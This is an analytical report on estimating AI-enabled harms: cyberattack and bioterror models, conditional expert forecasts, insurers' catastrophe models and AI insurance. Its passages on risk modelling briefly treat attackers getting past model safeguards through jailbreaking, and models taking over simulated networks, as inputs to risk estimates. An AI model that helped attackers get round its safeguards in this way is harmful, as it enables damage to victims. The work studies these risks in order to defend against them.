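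The uncertainty is much larger than the effect. For late-2025 AI, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. This range is for average annual damage, so the loss in any one year could vary more, especially if a rare attack did extreme harm. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The late-2025 column is also out of date, because AISI has tested models in 2026 that can take over entire simulated networks.

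### Results across the nine scenarios

In seven of the nine scenarios, the models estimated greater expected damage with the AI of the time than without it. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs, where Claude predicted that AI would help write personalised emails and research their recipients. The increases came mainly from additional attackers in some scenarios, and mainly from a higher chance of success or greater damage in others.

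The two exceptions were ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by a leading state. Claude's reasoning was that current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. That is possible, but the researchers found a second cause. Claude often gave a narrower and more symmetrical range than the baseline, which lowers the average.

Suppose the baseline is again 10 groups with a range of 1 to 40, which averages 13.5. If Claude keeps 10 as the most likely number but narrows the range to between 8 and 12, the average falls to 10. Expected damage then drops by about a quarter, even though Claude has not predicted that any group would give up. Narrower ranges may also have hidden part of the increase in the other seven scenarios.

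### Where human experts and Claude disagreed

In the ransomware scenario, Claude's probabilities for the steps of the attack were within 6% of the human experts' on average, and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack were much lower than the experts', by as much as 70%. The experts also expected a much larger increase in total damage, more than ten times larger in some comparisons.

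The gap becomes so large because the estimates are multiplied together. If Claude's estimates for groups, attempts and damage were each 70% below the human estimates, its total would be 97% lower, even with the same estimate for the chance of success. The $258 million and $590 million calculated from Claude's estimates would therefore probably be much higher with human estimates. Claude's totals for the eight scenarios without human estimates may also be too low.

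The human experts may have been wrong. One estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently overlooking the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. A few very high estimates raised the average total above the middle half of the human distribution.

Claude made a different kind of error, sometimes predicting less uplift from a system that could solve harder tasks even though, according to the prompt, that system could also solve all the easier ones. Its five personas' estimates also varied less than those of the nine people. The researchers note that the personas may have been too similar, in which case their narrow range understates the uncertainty.

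The experts' written reasons show what they disagreed about, which the averages do not. Some thought AI would increase the number of attackers by letting less skilled criminals enter the business. Others argued that the main barrier was being accepted by an established ransomware operation, one of which had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new affiliates. This disagreement was about how criminals organise themselves, so improvements in cybersecurity benchmarks would not settle it.

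### When attackers and defenders react

All the factors in SaferAI's models depend on benchmark scores, so the models account for some of the ways greater capability can raise several factors together. They otherwise assume that the factors are independent. In the models, the number of attackers does not depend on how much money attackers make, and defences do not change with the amount of damage companies suffer.

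The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger objected that the number of attacks may rise steeply if attacks become very profitable. He also argued that heavy losses would push companies to improve their defences, and that attackers would run out of easy targets.

The ransomware figures show why the objection matters. Without AI, a group earns about $2.1 million a year in ransoms. With the most likely values for late-2025 AI, that rises to about $5 million, but the number of groups rises only from 10 to 12. If the extra income attracted 20 groups instead, annual damage would be about $430 million, compared with $258 million in the original estimate. If there were 12 groups but companies improved their defences until the chance of success fell back to 6.4%, damage would be about $150 million. If both happened, damage would be about $250 million, which is close to the original estimate only by coincidence.

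SaferAI's researchers say the main drawbacks of their models include being static and relying on only two benchmarks. They kept defences fixed because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They could use a copula, a function that describes how quantities vary together, to represent the links between factors. But experts would then have to estimate more numbers, and the researchers doubt the gain would be worth the added error. A copula would also not show the order of events, such as defences improving a year after losses rise.

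A model based on attackers' costs might do better on this point. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe research by Rodriguez and colleagues that identifies the steps taking up at least 10% of an attack's resources and measures how much AI reduces the cost of those steps. Comparing attackers' costs with expected ransoms would indicate when an attack becomes worth attempting. SaferAI instead estimates the likelihood of each step, an approach it considers easier to apply to other kinds of risk.

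SaferAI's models also assume that attackers have full use of an AI system's dangerous capabilities, either by getting past its safeguards or by using a system that has none. Murray and colleagues suggest adding another factor for the chance that an attacker obtains this access. It should apply only to the damage that AI adds, because attackers who are refused access can still attack without it. If a quarter of attackers obtained access, annual damage would be about $141 million, compared with $102 million if none did and $258 million if all did.

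A multiplier cannot produce an estimate for an attack that does not happen today, because the attack's baseline is zero. The researchers say entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach.

### Many narrow questions or one broad question

Roger also doubted that experts should estimate the individual factors at all. He expected better results from giving them a detailed description of an AI system and asking how much damage it would cause each year. The experts could then consider profits, defences, government action and anything else they thought important. They could also use what they knew about the system beyond its benchmark scores, which he considered a poor guide to the impact of a model such as Claude Mythos Preview.

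The authors replied that their experts found narrow questions easier to reason about. They cited older research in which breaking a question into parts improved people's estimates, but acknowledged that it might not apply to this kind of model. With a broad question, two experts may imagine different attackers and victims, so a disagreement about the total could be a misunderstanding. Separate estimates also show which factor contributes most to the risk and let a reader who rejects the total find the number they dispute.

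Roger doubted that easier agreement was an advantage. If experts agree on every factor but disagree about total damage, they must disagree about how the factors combine. In that case, the organiser's choice of equation hides the most important uncertainty.

He is right that a precise breakdown can leave out what matters most, and the profit example shows how large the resulting error could be. But experts asked for the total may still overlook profits and defences, and others may be unable to tell whether they did. The authors are unsure whether narrow questions still help once the answers are combined. They would like to try both methods and use the broad answers to calibrate the narrow ones, but have lacked the time and money. The Forecasting Research Institute already asks panels of experts and skilled forecasters broad questions of this kind.

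A fair test would randomly divide experts into two groups before a year begins. One group would estimate that year's total ransomware losses directly, and the other would estimate the factors used to calculate them. Researchers would then compare both totals with the actual losses.

SaferAI has not yet validated its models against incident data. Validating their estimates of AI's effect will be difficult because losses vary so much for other reasons. In surveys by the security company Sophos, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack almost halved between 2024 and 2025. A drop that large could hide much of an increase caused by AI, and a similar rise in another year could be mistaken for one. Researchers would need records of which attacks used AI, as well as data on failed attempts, which victims and attackers rarely publish.

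### Righetti's model of a bioterrorist epidemic

Epidemics caused by lone attackers are too rare for their rate to be estimated from past cases, so Righetti asked how a specified gain in capability would change the risk. As Murray and colleagues describe it, the gain is a 10-percentage-point increase, due to AI, in the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza. Righetti estimated that this would raise the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. If those probabilities stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 1.5% without the gain and 9.6% with it.

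This forecast is conditional on an AI system providing such a gain. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues did not find one, but it could not quite exclude a gain of 10 points, because the upper end of its confidence interval corresponds to about 17% of participants completing the core tasks with AI, against 6.6% without it. Making a pathogen would also require more than completing the trial's separate tasks.

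The forecast depends heavily on how many people already have the ability. If, for simplicity, the risk is proportional to the share of people who are capable, a 10-point gain in that share raises the risk from 0.15% to 1.0% only if the share starts at about 1.8% and rises to 11.8%. If 5% were capable at the start, the same gain would triple the risk to 0.45%. If 0.5% were capable, it would raise the risk to about 3%. A trial that reports only the gain in percentage points therefore omits the starting share, which the forecast needs.

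Another assumption is that undergraduates represent the people who might attempt an attack. Those people may be less able, or may work alone without a university's equipment and advice. If AI also doubled the number of attempts, the annual probability would be about 2% instead of 1%.

Errors that affect both probabilities equally distort the proportional increase less than the probabilities themselves. For example, if Righetti overestimated by half the chance that a capable attacker would start an epidemic, both probabilities would be too high by half, but their ratio would hardly change. SaferAI's comparisons with and without AI share this advantage, as long as the same people estimate both cases.

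The historical record is little help in checking the forecast. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk, but 50 years without a lone-wolf epidemic would put the 95% upper bound at about 6% a year, which is compatible with both of Righetti's probabilities. It would take about 300 such years to rule out an annual probability of 1%. The ransomware model implies more than a hundred successful attacks a year even without AI, so good records could reveal a large error within a few years. Researchers can test only some of the assumptions in Righetti's model, mainly by repeating uplift trials with newer AI systems and with participants who more closely resemble likely attackers.

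## Expert forecasts conditional on AI capability

Righetti's estimate is a conditional forecast, a probability that assumes some other event or capability has occurred. It assumes that AI gives people a particular gain in skill, and it doesn't cover whether or when that will happen. Conditional forecasts separate two questions that call for different knowledge. People who follow AI research can best judge when a capability will arrive, while specialists in terrorism, disease or network security can better judge how likely an incident is if it does.

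The answers combine as follows:

P(incident) = P(capability) × P(incident if capability) + P(no capability) × P(incident if no capability)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that by January AI will be able to take over a power station's control systems. She puts the chance of an attack causing a major blackout during the year at 4% if AI can do this and 1% if it cannot. Her overall forecast is 0.3 × 4% + 0.7 × 1% = 1.9%. A colleague accepts the 4% and the 1% but thinks the capability is 80% likely, so his forecast is 3.4%. They disagree only about AI progress, and a test in January can settle that. Both should then forecast 4% if the test shows that AI has the capability, and 1% if it shows that AI does not.

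### Conditions that signal risk without causing it

The gap between two conditional forecasts does not show how much of the risk the capability causes. Suppose AI progress next year is equally likely to be fast or slow, and the chance of a serious attack is 2% if it is fast and 0.5% if it is slow, whether or not a model passes a certain chemistry exam. A model passes the exam in 90% of the fast futures and 10% of the slow ones. The chance of an attack is then 1.85% if a model passes and 0.65% if none does.

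The forecast risk of an attack nearly triples if an AI model passes the exam, but the exam itself does not affect the risk. Banning models from taking it would therefore prevent no attacks. Forecasters can still use the result as a signal of how fast AI is improving, but a government choosing a policy needs an estimate of how that policy would affect the risk.

### The 2025 forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

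The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of how large language models (LLMs) might change the risk of an epidemic. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most of them with doctorates, and 22 generalists who had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. It asked them how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that probability would change in 13 AI capability scenarios.

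The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% assuming that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in the first quarter of 2026. The test measures the ability to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. The estimate rose by a similar amount for some other capabilities. The institute describes the generalists' results as similar to the experts'.

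The outcome is measured two years after the condition, so a forecaster told that AI had matched leading virologists by early 2026 might infer that progress was fast and that AI systems would be able to do much more by 2028. Some of the rise to 1.5% may therefore reflect other things forecasters would expect in such a future, as with the chemistry exam.

The institute also asked how safeguards would change the forecasts. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make living influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept the weights of frontier models private and protected the models against jailbreaking, meaning prompts that get around a model's refusals, and if companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA screened their customers and orders.

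On these medians, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase over the 0.3% baseline. But screening would also hinder attackers who do not use AI, so part of the reduction may be in the baseline risk. The 0.4% forecast is conditional on governments and companies adopting the measures. With an even chance of adoption, the forecast would be about 0.8%.

### A capability that arrived early

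In the survey, which ran from December 2024 to February 2025 according to TIME, most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

This does not by itself make the 1.5% estimate wrong, because forecasters can misjudge when AI will reach a given capability and still be right about the effects of that capability.

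But the 0.3% forecast is out of date once the capability arrives. Anyone who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability must think the capability has at most a 20% chance of arriving in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. One person's forecasts should follow this rule, though group medians need not. When the capability arrives, that person should move to 1.5%, unless something else they have learned changes the estimate.

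The early arrival may be a reason to revise the conditional estimate. Participants who expected the result in the 2030s may have pictured a system much stronger than o3 in other respects, in which case 1.5% is too high. Or AI may be improving faster than they thought, in which case the systems of 2028 will be more dangerous than they assumed and 1.5% is too low. The institute told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again, which would show whether they raised their forecasts as they had said they would.

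### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

A follow-up study asked forecasters for predictions that could be checked within months. Active Site, the nonprofit behind the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, approached the institute in August 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions by 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

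| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast of all 77 participants | 12% | 27% |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, with the biosecurity experts in between. The groups were small, and none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant at the 5% level. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the groups stayed in this order more than 75% of the time.

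The superforecasters did better mainly because they judged the difficulty of the tasks more accurately. Their median forecasts imply that AI would double the success rate, while the virologists' imply that it would raise the rate by a third. The virologists were closer on relative uplift, since the observed success rate was lower with AI than without it, though the trial was too small to establish AI's effect.

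Participants also forecast the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The definition includes accidental releases, such as laboratory leaks. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately also disagreed widely, with a median of 0.18% and the middle half of their answers running from 0.01% to 0.725%.

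Three months later, 65 of the participants answered again, knowing the trial's result. Of these, 26 lowered their outbreak forecast, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of answers also narrowed substantially. But participants had also seen one another's forecasts, so some may have moved towards the group.

Agreement among forecasts is weak evidence that they are accurate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares estimates from AI models with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The middle 90% of the models' estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, while the researchers' estimates ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' estimates are probably similar because the models were trained on much the same text, which gives them no special knowledge of the future.

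All 77 participants in the follow-up made their first forecasts after o3 had matched the virologists. If the new panel had accepted the 2025 panel's conditional estimate, its median should have been near 1.5%, but it was 0.3%. The new panel may have included more sceptics, or some of its members may not have known about the test. Forecasters may also have found the test result more alarming when it was hypothetical than after it had happened. The laboratory trial gives some support to a lower figure, since o3 was among the models that did not clearly help novices there.

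Parry and colleagues then asked how a different trial result would change the forecasts. If a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of the AI group succeeded, against 5% of the internet-only group, the median outbreak forecast would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. The forecast risk would therefore slightly more than double if the AI group were five times as likely to succeed.

One explanation is that novices account for only part of the risk. Suppose 0.2 percentage points of the 0.3% come from laboratory accidents, states and trained scientists, and don't depend on novices' skill. The other 0.1 points come from novices and grow in proportion to their success rate. If novices succeed five times as often, their part rises to 0.5 points and the total to 0.7%. If half the AI group succeeded, a tenfold gain, the total would be 1.2%, close to the median forecast of 1.3% for that case.

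The participants did not report such a split, and the figures also fit other explanations. For instance, a novice who has made a virus may never release it, or the virus may not spread. Participants did expect success in the trial to be linked to success in making influenza virus, and less strongly to an outbreak.

The panel also thought a fivefold gain was a long way off. After seeing the result, they expected 7% of participants using AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. This panel had overestimated AI in a laboratory, while the 2025 panel had underestimated it on a written test. A conditional forecast therefore has to specify exactly what AI must do, because "expert-level virology" could describe success in either setting.

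### MIT's survey of 24 risks

Forecasts can also be conditional on what people do about AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports an MIT survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk between 2025 and 2030 under two scenarios. The business-as-usual scenario assumes no new measures against AI risks, while the other assumes that governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address them. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers.

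Experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or the global collapse of democracy. Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows four of the highest.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic measures |
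|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

These numbers describe different events from the epidemic forecasts, which look much lower. An annual risk of 1.5% amounts to about 7% over five years, and MIT's definition includes purely financial losses of $100 billion, a tenth of the $1 trillion in the epidemic follow-up. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments, which used much stricter definitions such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

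MIT also reports averages, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. A few very high answers can raise an average well above the median. For example, the 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for existential catastrophe, but their average was 16.2%.

It would be wrong to combine the 18 probabilities, because one catastrophe may count under several headings. An AI-assisted biological weapon, for example, fits both of the first two rows. A calculation that ignored this overlap and treated the risks as independent would turn 18 probabilities of 10% into an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint probability and warn against inferring one.

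Other features of the survey may have raised the estimates. The participants were specialists in AI risk, many of whom volunteered, and each rated only the risks they knew about. Even with pragmatic measures, none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. That may partly reflect the format, because people who divide points among five boxes tend to put some in each.

The main limitation for a capability forecaster is that neither scenario specifies how capable AI will be. Each expert had to assume a rate of progress, so nobody can tell how much to raise the 21.5% if AI improves faster than expected. The experts separately rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors, with information, finance and national security ranking highest. These ratings use a five-point scale and are not part of the probability estimates, so a forecaster cannot use them to calculate how much the risk would fall if a sector improved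 its defences.

### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from similar drivers' records, but AI extinction has no comparable past cases. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from small impacts and applying physics, but no such theory exists for AI. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament, the median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

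They argue that a good record on other questions does not solve the problem, because it cannot show whether someone overestimates very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other forecaster would score better on a standard measure of accuracy.

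This figure assumes that the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same ones, their scores differ only where the true probability is below 1%, and about 100,000 forecasts would be enough. If the test used only events that rare, it would need little more than 1,000. Such a test would be laborious but possible, though it would not show whether skill at forecasting other rare events carries over to AI catastrophes. Replacing experts with language models does not avoid the difficulty. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calibrating the models' estimates against real outcomes is unsolved, and human estimates are an uncertain baseline because groups of experts disagree.

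The objection is weaker for the epidemic forecasts, because epidemics and laboratory accidents have happened before, although never with AI of the kind the scenarios describe. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones, where forecasters can build up a track record. On their view, then, a forecast of when a capability will arrive can be useful even if the forecast of what happens afterward is a guess.

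Defenders of these probabilities reply that decisions require at least a rough estimate. A government that does nothing because it considers a risk "negligible" has also made an estimate, using a word that people interpret differently. One reader commented below Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that uncertainty also weakens their own argument. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

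Some decisions require more precise estimates than others. Suppose a measure would halve the annual chance of an epidemic that costs $1 trillion. If the measure costs $2 billion a year, it is worthwhile only when that chance is above 0.4%, and forecasters in the follow-up gave estimates both above and below that threshold. If it costs $20 million a year, the threshold is 0.004%, and at least three-quarters of them would support it despite their 200-fold disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend choosing policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates.

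The reply does not answer their further argument that limits on people's freedom, such as a ban on publishing model weights, need reasons that a government can explain to the people they burden. An unexplained probability is not such a reason, even if it turns out to be accurate. Forecasters who publish their reasoning partly meet this demand.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes that forecasters keep giving probabilities but give more than one. In its example, someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and at most four in six, and a guess based on the visible sides would be one in three. Lohn calls the lower bound "belief" and the upper bound "plausibility", and uses the gap between them to measure ignorance.

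An expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe may have strong evidence, with a quarter of it pointing towards catastrophe and the rest against. Or the expert may have almost no evidence, and be 0.1% certain that catastrophe will happen and 0.3% certain that it will not, which is the same ratio. In the second case, belief in catastrophe is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%. Those two figures would give a policymaker good reason to fund more research, but the policymaker would still have to decide what to do before the results came in.

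## How insurers and other industries estimate changing hazards

Insurers regularly price the risk of disasters that have no exact precedent, such as the first major hurricane to pass directly over a particular city. Collecting enough claims to estimate the risk would take centuries, so they simulate the losses with a catastrophe model. When the hazard itself is changing, the frequency of events may shift before anyone has enough data to measure it.

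### What a catastrophe model calculates

A catastrophe model for storms has four components. The hazard component is a catalogue of simulated storms that lists each storm's expected annual frequency and the wind speeds it would produce at each location. The exposure component lists the insured buildings and their values. The vulnerability component estimates how much of a building's value a given wind speed would destroy. The financial component applies the policies' deductibles and limits to calculate what the insurer pays.

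The main output is an exceedance curve, which gives the chance that losses in a year will reach or exceed any given amount. The table shows a made-up portfolio with only three possible storms.

| Storm | Expected number a year | Insurer's loss | Chance of at least one loss this large in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.1 | $100 million | 11.7% |
| Severe | 0.02 | $500 million | 2.4% |
| Extreme | 0.004 | $2 billion | 0.4% |

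The average annual loss is $28 million, but an insurer that held only that much could not pay for a single storm. To cover the year's largest storm in 199 years out of 200, it needs $500 million. This excludes the extreme storm, which has a 0.4% chance of happening in a year, below the 0.5% cutoff. If a warmer climate raises that chance to 0.6%, the capital requirement quadruples to $2 billion, although the average annual loss rises by only 14%, to $32 million.

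Avanzi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Financial Analysis (DFA) of General Insurers under Climate Change*, note that commercial catastrophe models can represent complex environmental processes, but insurers find the results hard to interpret because the models' details are usually secret. A catastrophe model for AI incidents would have a more basic problem. Meteorologists can use physics to simulate plausible storms, but there is no comparable theory for generating a list of plausible AI incidents and their frequencies.

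### Rates that depend on measured conditions

Engineers who design dams and flood walls have traditionally assumed stationarity, meaning that river flows vary within a fixed range that can be estimated from past records. *Stationarity Is Dead* (Milly et al., 2008) argued that human-caused climate change had undermined this assumption and that water planners should no longer treat it as the default.

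Defenders of stationary models replied that changing conditions do not always justify adding a trend to a model. Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) argued in *Stationarity is undead* that a model with a trend has more quantities to estimate, so when records are short, its forecasts may be more uncertain than a simpler model's. Suppose a river floods three times in 25 years and six times in the next 25. The rate seems to have doubled, but even with a constant rate, at least six of the nine floods would fall in the later period about 25% of the time. A planner who extended the apparent trend for another 50 years might build a much larger flood wall than the town needs.

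The two positions leave room for a model in which the rate changes for a known reason. Avanzi and colleagues make the number and size of disasters depend on measured conditions, such as temperature, rainfall and air pressure. In simplified form, with one condition:

expected number of events in a year = exp(a + b × condition)

The capability equation given earlier has the same form. If b were 0.3 per degree of warming, each extra degree would raise the expected number of events by 35%. Unlike a trend fitted to dates, the equation predicts no increase if the temperature stops rising.

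Avanzi and colleagues first adjust past disaster losses for inflation and growth in real national output, so that greater exposure does not look like worse weather. For example, a cyclone that cost $100 million counts as $600 million if prices have since doubled and real output has tripled. They then forecast losses by running many simulations. Each one picks a climate model at random from a group, corrects its bias using past observations, and adds random variation. The resulting weather determines how many disasters happen and how much each costs.

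They repeat the simulations under four scenarios for emissions and economic growth. In their Australian case study, the interaction between economic growth and physical risk strongly affected insurers' results, an effect that a model with stationary losses and no climate scenarios would have missed. Their method relies on past relations between weather and losses, which they acknowledge may change if the climate passes a tipping point. They also acknowledge that they have not included uncertainty in the estimated coefficients.

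### Nuclear accidents: frequency and severity

Nuclear analysts have far fewer events to study than storm insurers do. One option is to estimate the risk by combining the chances of possible failures inside a plant, as in the probabilistic risk assessments described earlier. Wheatley and colleagues cite statistical studies, almost all of which found such assessments far too optimistic. Specialists in the method reply that the estimates differ because many assessments have a limited scope, covering only normal operation or faults that start inside the plant.

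Wheatley and colleagues instead worked from past accidents. They compiled 174 by searching published sources for events at nuclear facilities from 1946 to 2014 that killed at least one person or did at least $50,000 of property damage. They added $6 million to an accident's cost for each death. They set the threshold for the main analysis at $20 million because smaller accidents often go unreported.

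Their model of a falling accident rate per reactor fitted better when they allowed a break at Chernobyl in 1986. After the break, the decline was not statistically significant. Their recommended rate of 0.002 to 0.003 accidents per reactor per year gives 0.8 to 1.2 accidents a year for the 388 reactors then operating. The average rate since 1990, 0.0034, gives 1.3 a year.

They estimated severity separately, using accidents since 1980. For a loss of x million dollars, the chance that an accident costs more than x is

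P(loss > x) = (20 ÷ x)^0.55

In this formula, a loss ten times larger is 28% as likely. Because the exponent is below 1, the average loss is infinite unless there is a limit on the size of an accident. The expected damage is about $1.5 billion a year if that limit is the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, and about $5.5 billion a year if it is ten times higher. Data on past accidents are not enough to determine which limit is right.

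At 0.003 accidents per reactor per year, the top of the recommended range, the expected number is 1.16 accidents a year. The severity model implies that about 1.1% of accidents would cost at least as much as Fukushima, so the chance of such a loss is about 1.3% a year. This estimate includes an even heavier tail for losses above $1.1 billion, which is based on only five accidents. With the bottom of the range and no heavier tail, the chance falls to about 0.5%. Wheatley and colleagues, who estimated the tail, describe the uncertainty as tremendous.

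The database used news reports in English, so it may miss accidents in places where other languages are spoken, and recorded rates differ between regions by up to a factor of three. The costs include fines and court claims, which depend on a country's laws as well as on the damage. The breaks in frequency and severity also fall close to famous disasters. Because the researchers looked at the data before choosing where to divide it, the statistical tests probably make the breaks seem more certain than they are.

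As in the study, a forecaster of AI incidents can divide the number of incidents by the amount of AI use, let that rate change over time, check it for abrupt shifts, and model severity separately from frequency. The obstacles described earlier remain: there is no reliable count of AI use, and agents that run on the same model share its faults.

AI also changes faster than nuclear power or cars. Trout and colleagues estimate that one cycle of development, deployment and learning from use takes about 50 years for nuclear plants, 10 years for cars and 8 months for AI agents. By those estimates, the 45 years of reactor data behind the accident rate cover less than one cycle, while two years of AI data cover three. An incident rate calculated from 45 years of AI data would average over dozens of generations of technology.

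### Why AI insurers distrust past claims

Insurers usually enter a new market by selling limited cover and expanding it as claims accumulate. Trout and colleagues argue that this will not work for AI agents, because the claims will come from systems that customers no longer use. At the four-month doubling time mentioned earlier, the length of tasks that agents can complete would grow eightfold during a one-year policy. The claim rate may not rise as fast, but an insurer has little reason to assume it will stay the same.

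Insurers also have few records of severe claims. Consumers in the United States filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140% from 2024, but cases often take years, and many end in private settlements. Insurers may not recognise the relevant claims in their own files. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 was in "silent coverage", meaning older policies that don't mention AI and whose premiums don't account for it. An insurer may therefore record a claim for bad advice from a chatbot as ordinary professional negligence.

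Average losses are a less useful guide to risk when customers depend on the same few AI providers. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the average loss is $10 million a year and the chance of losing more than $20 million is about 0.2%. If all the claims come from one defect in a shared model, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of losing $1 billion.

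*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It identifies dependence on the same underlying models as the clearest new problem for insurers. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon similarly told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one customer but could not readily price a provider's mistake that harmed many at once. The comparison relies mainly on insurers' public statements, so it shows what insurers say they cover rather than what they would pay.

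The dependence is only partial. Trout and colleagues point out that AI providers run several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup helps more when a service goes offline than when a faulty model gives harmful answers while seeming to work normally, because in the second case nobody knows to switch. For now, Trout and colleagues advise insurers to consider excluding losses caused by failures at the model provider, which would protect insurers but leave customers exposed to one of the largest risks.

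### Current tests as evidence for prices

Trout and colleagues propose that insurers use the results of current tests as "quasi-actuarial data", a partial substitute for past claims. Insurers would also measure how much each customer uses AI, adjust the price for safeguards and type of business, and add a charge for failures that could affect many customers. A simplified version is

expected annual loss = uses × failures per use × claims per failure × average claim

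Suppose a company's telephone agent takes two million calls a year, and testers find seriously wrong advice in 3 of every 10,000 test calls. If real calls resemble the test calls, the agent will give seriously wrong advice about 600 times a year. If one in 300 of those failures leads to a claim, and the average claim is $20,000, the expected annual loss is $40,000. If only one in 3,000 does, the expected loss is $4,000. The insurer's price depends as much on the share of failures that lead to claims as on the failure rate, and testing the agent can measure only the failure rate.

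No published study appears to compare AI customers' test scores with their later claims. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models. The results varied widely between models of similar age and capability, apparently because their safeguards differed. This is evidence that tests can distinguish between customers whose models have similar capability scores, but it does not show that customers with worse results will make more claims.

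An insurer would need many customers to check whether those with better scores make fewer claims. If 1% of customers with good scores and 2% of those with poor scores made a claim in a year, the insurer would need about 2,300 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Many of those customers would probably change AI models before the year ended.

Test results are most likely to predict claims when the policy covers what the test measures. For example, Leung and colleagues report that the reinsurer Munich Re has insured against model drift since 2018. Model drift is a decline in a model's performance as real-world data move away from its training data, so a performance test is closely related to the insured event. Many more steps separate a test score from a payment for a wrongful-death lawsuit.

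Car insurance is a more hopeful precedent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, publishes crash-test ratings. Trout and colleagues report that the risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999, and attribute much of the improvement to design changes made in response to the ratings. But a car's structure changes little after the test, whereas an AI company can replace the model behind a product overnight.

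For this reason, Trout and colleagues want insurers to reassess customers during the policy. At first, specialists would repeat the tests and try to make the system fail. Later, cloud companies and model providers could supply continuous data on use and safeguards, much as a device in a car reports how far and how fast someone drives. An insurer could then respond when a pilot project with 1,000 tasks a month grew into a service handling a million. Frequent checks could also reduce adverse selection, in which careful customers refuse a price based on average risk and leave the insurer with the careless ones.

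### Estimating losses from imagined events

Neither claims nor tests cover a catastrophe that nobody has thought to look for. *Dark Speculation*, described earlier, has underwriters estimate the frequency and cost of written scenarios. Carpenter and colleagues then add the imagined losses to the observed ones:

expected annual loss = (observed frequency × average observed loss) + (estimated frequency × estimated loss of imagined events)

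Suppose two AI disasters in ten years cost an average of $500 million each. Those disasters contribute 0.2 × $500 million = $100 million a year to the expected loss. If underwriters add a disaster that hasn't happened, with an annual frequency of 1% and a cost of $5 billion, the expected loss rises by $50 million to $150 million a year.

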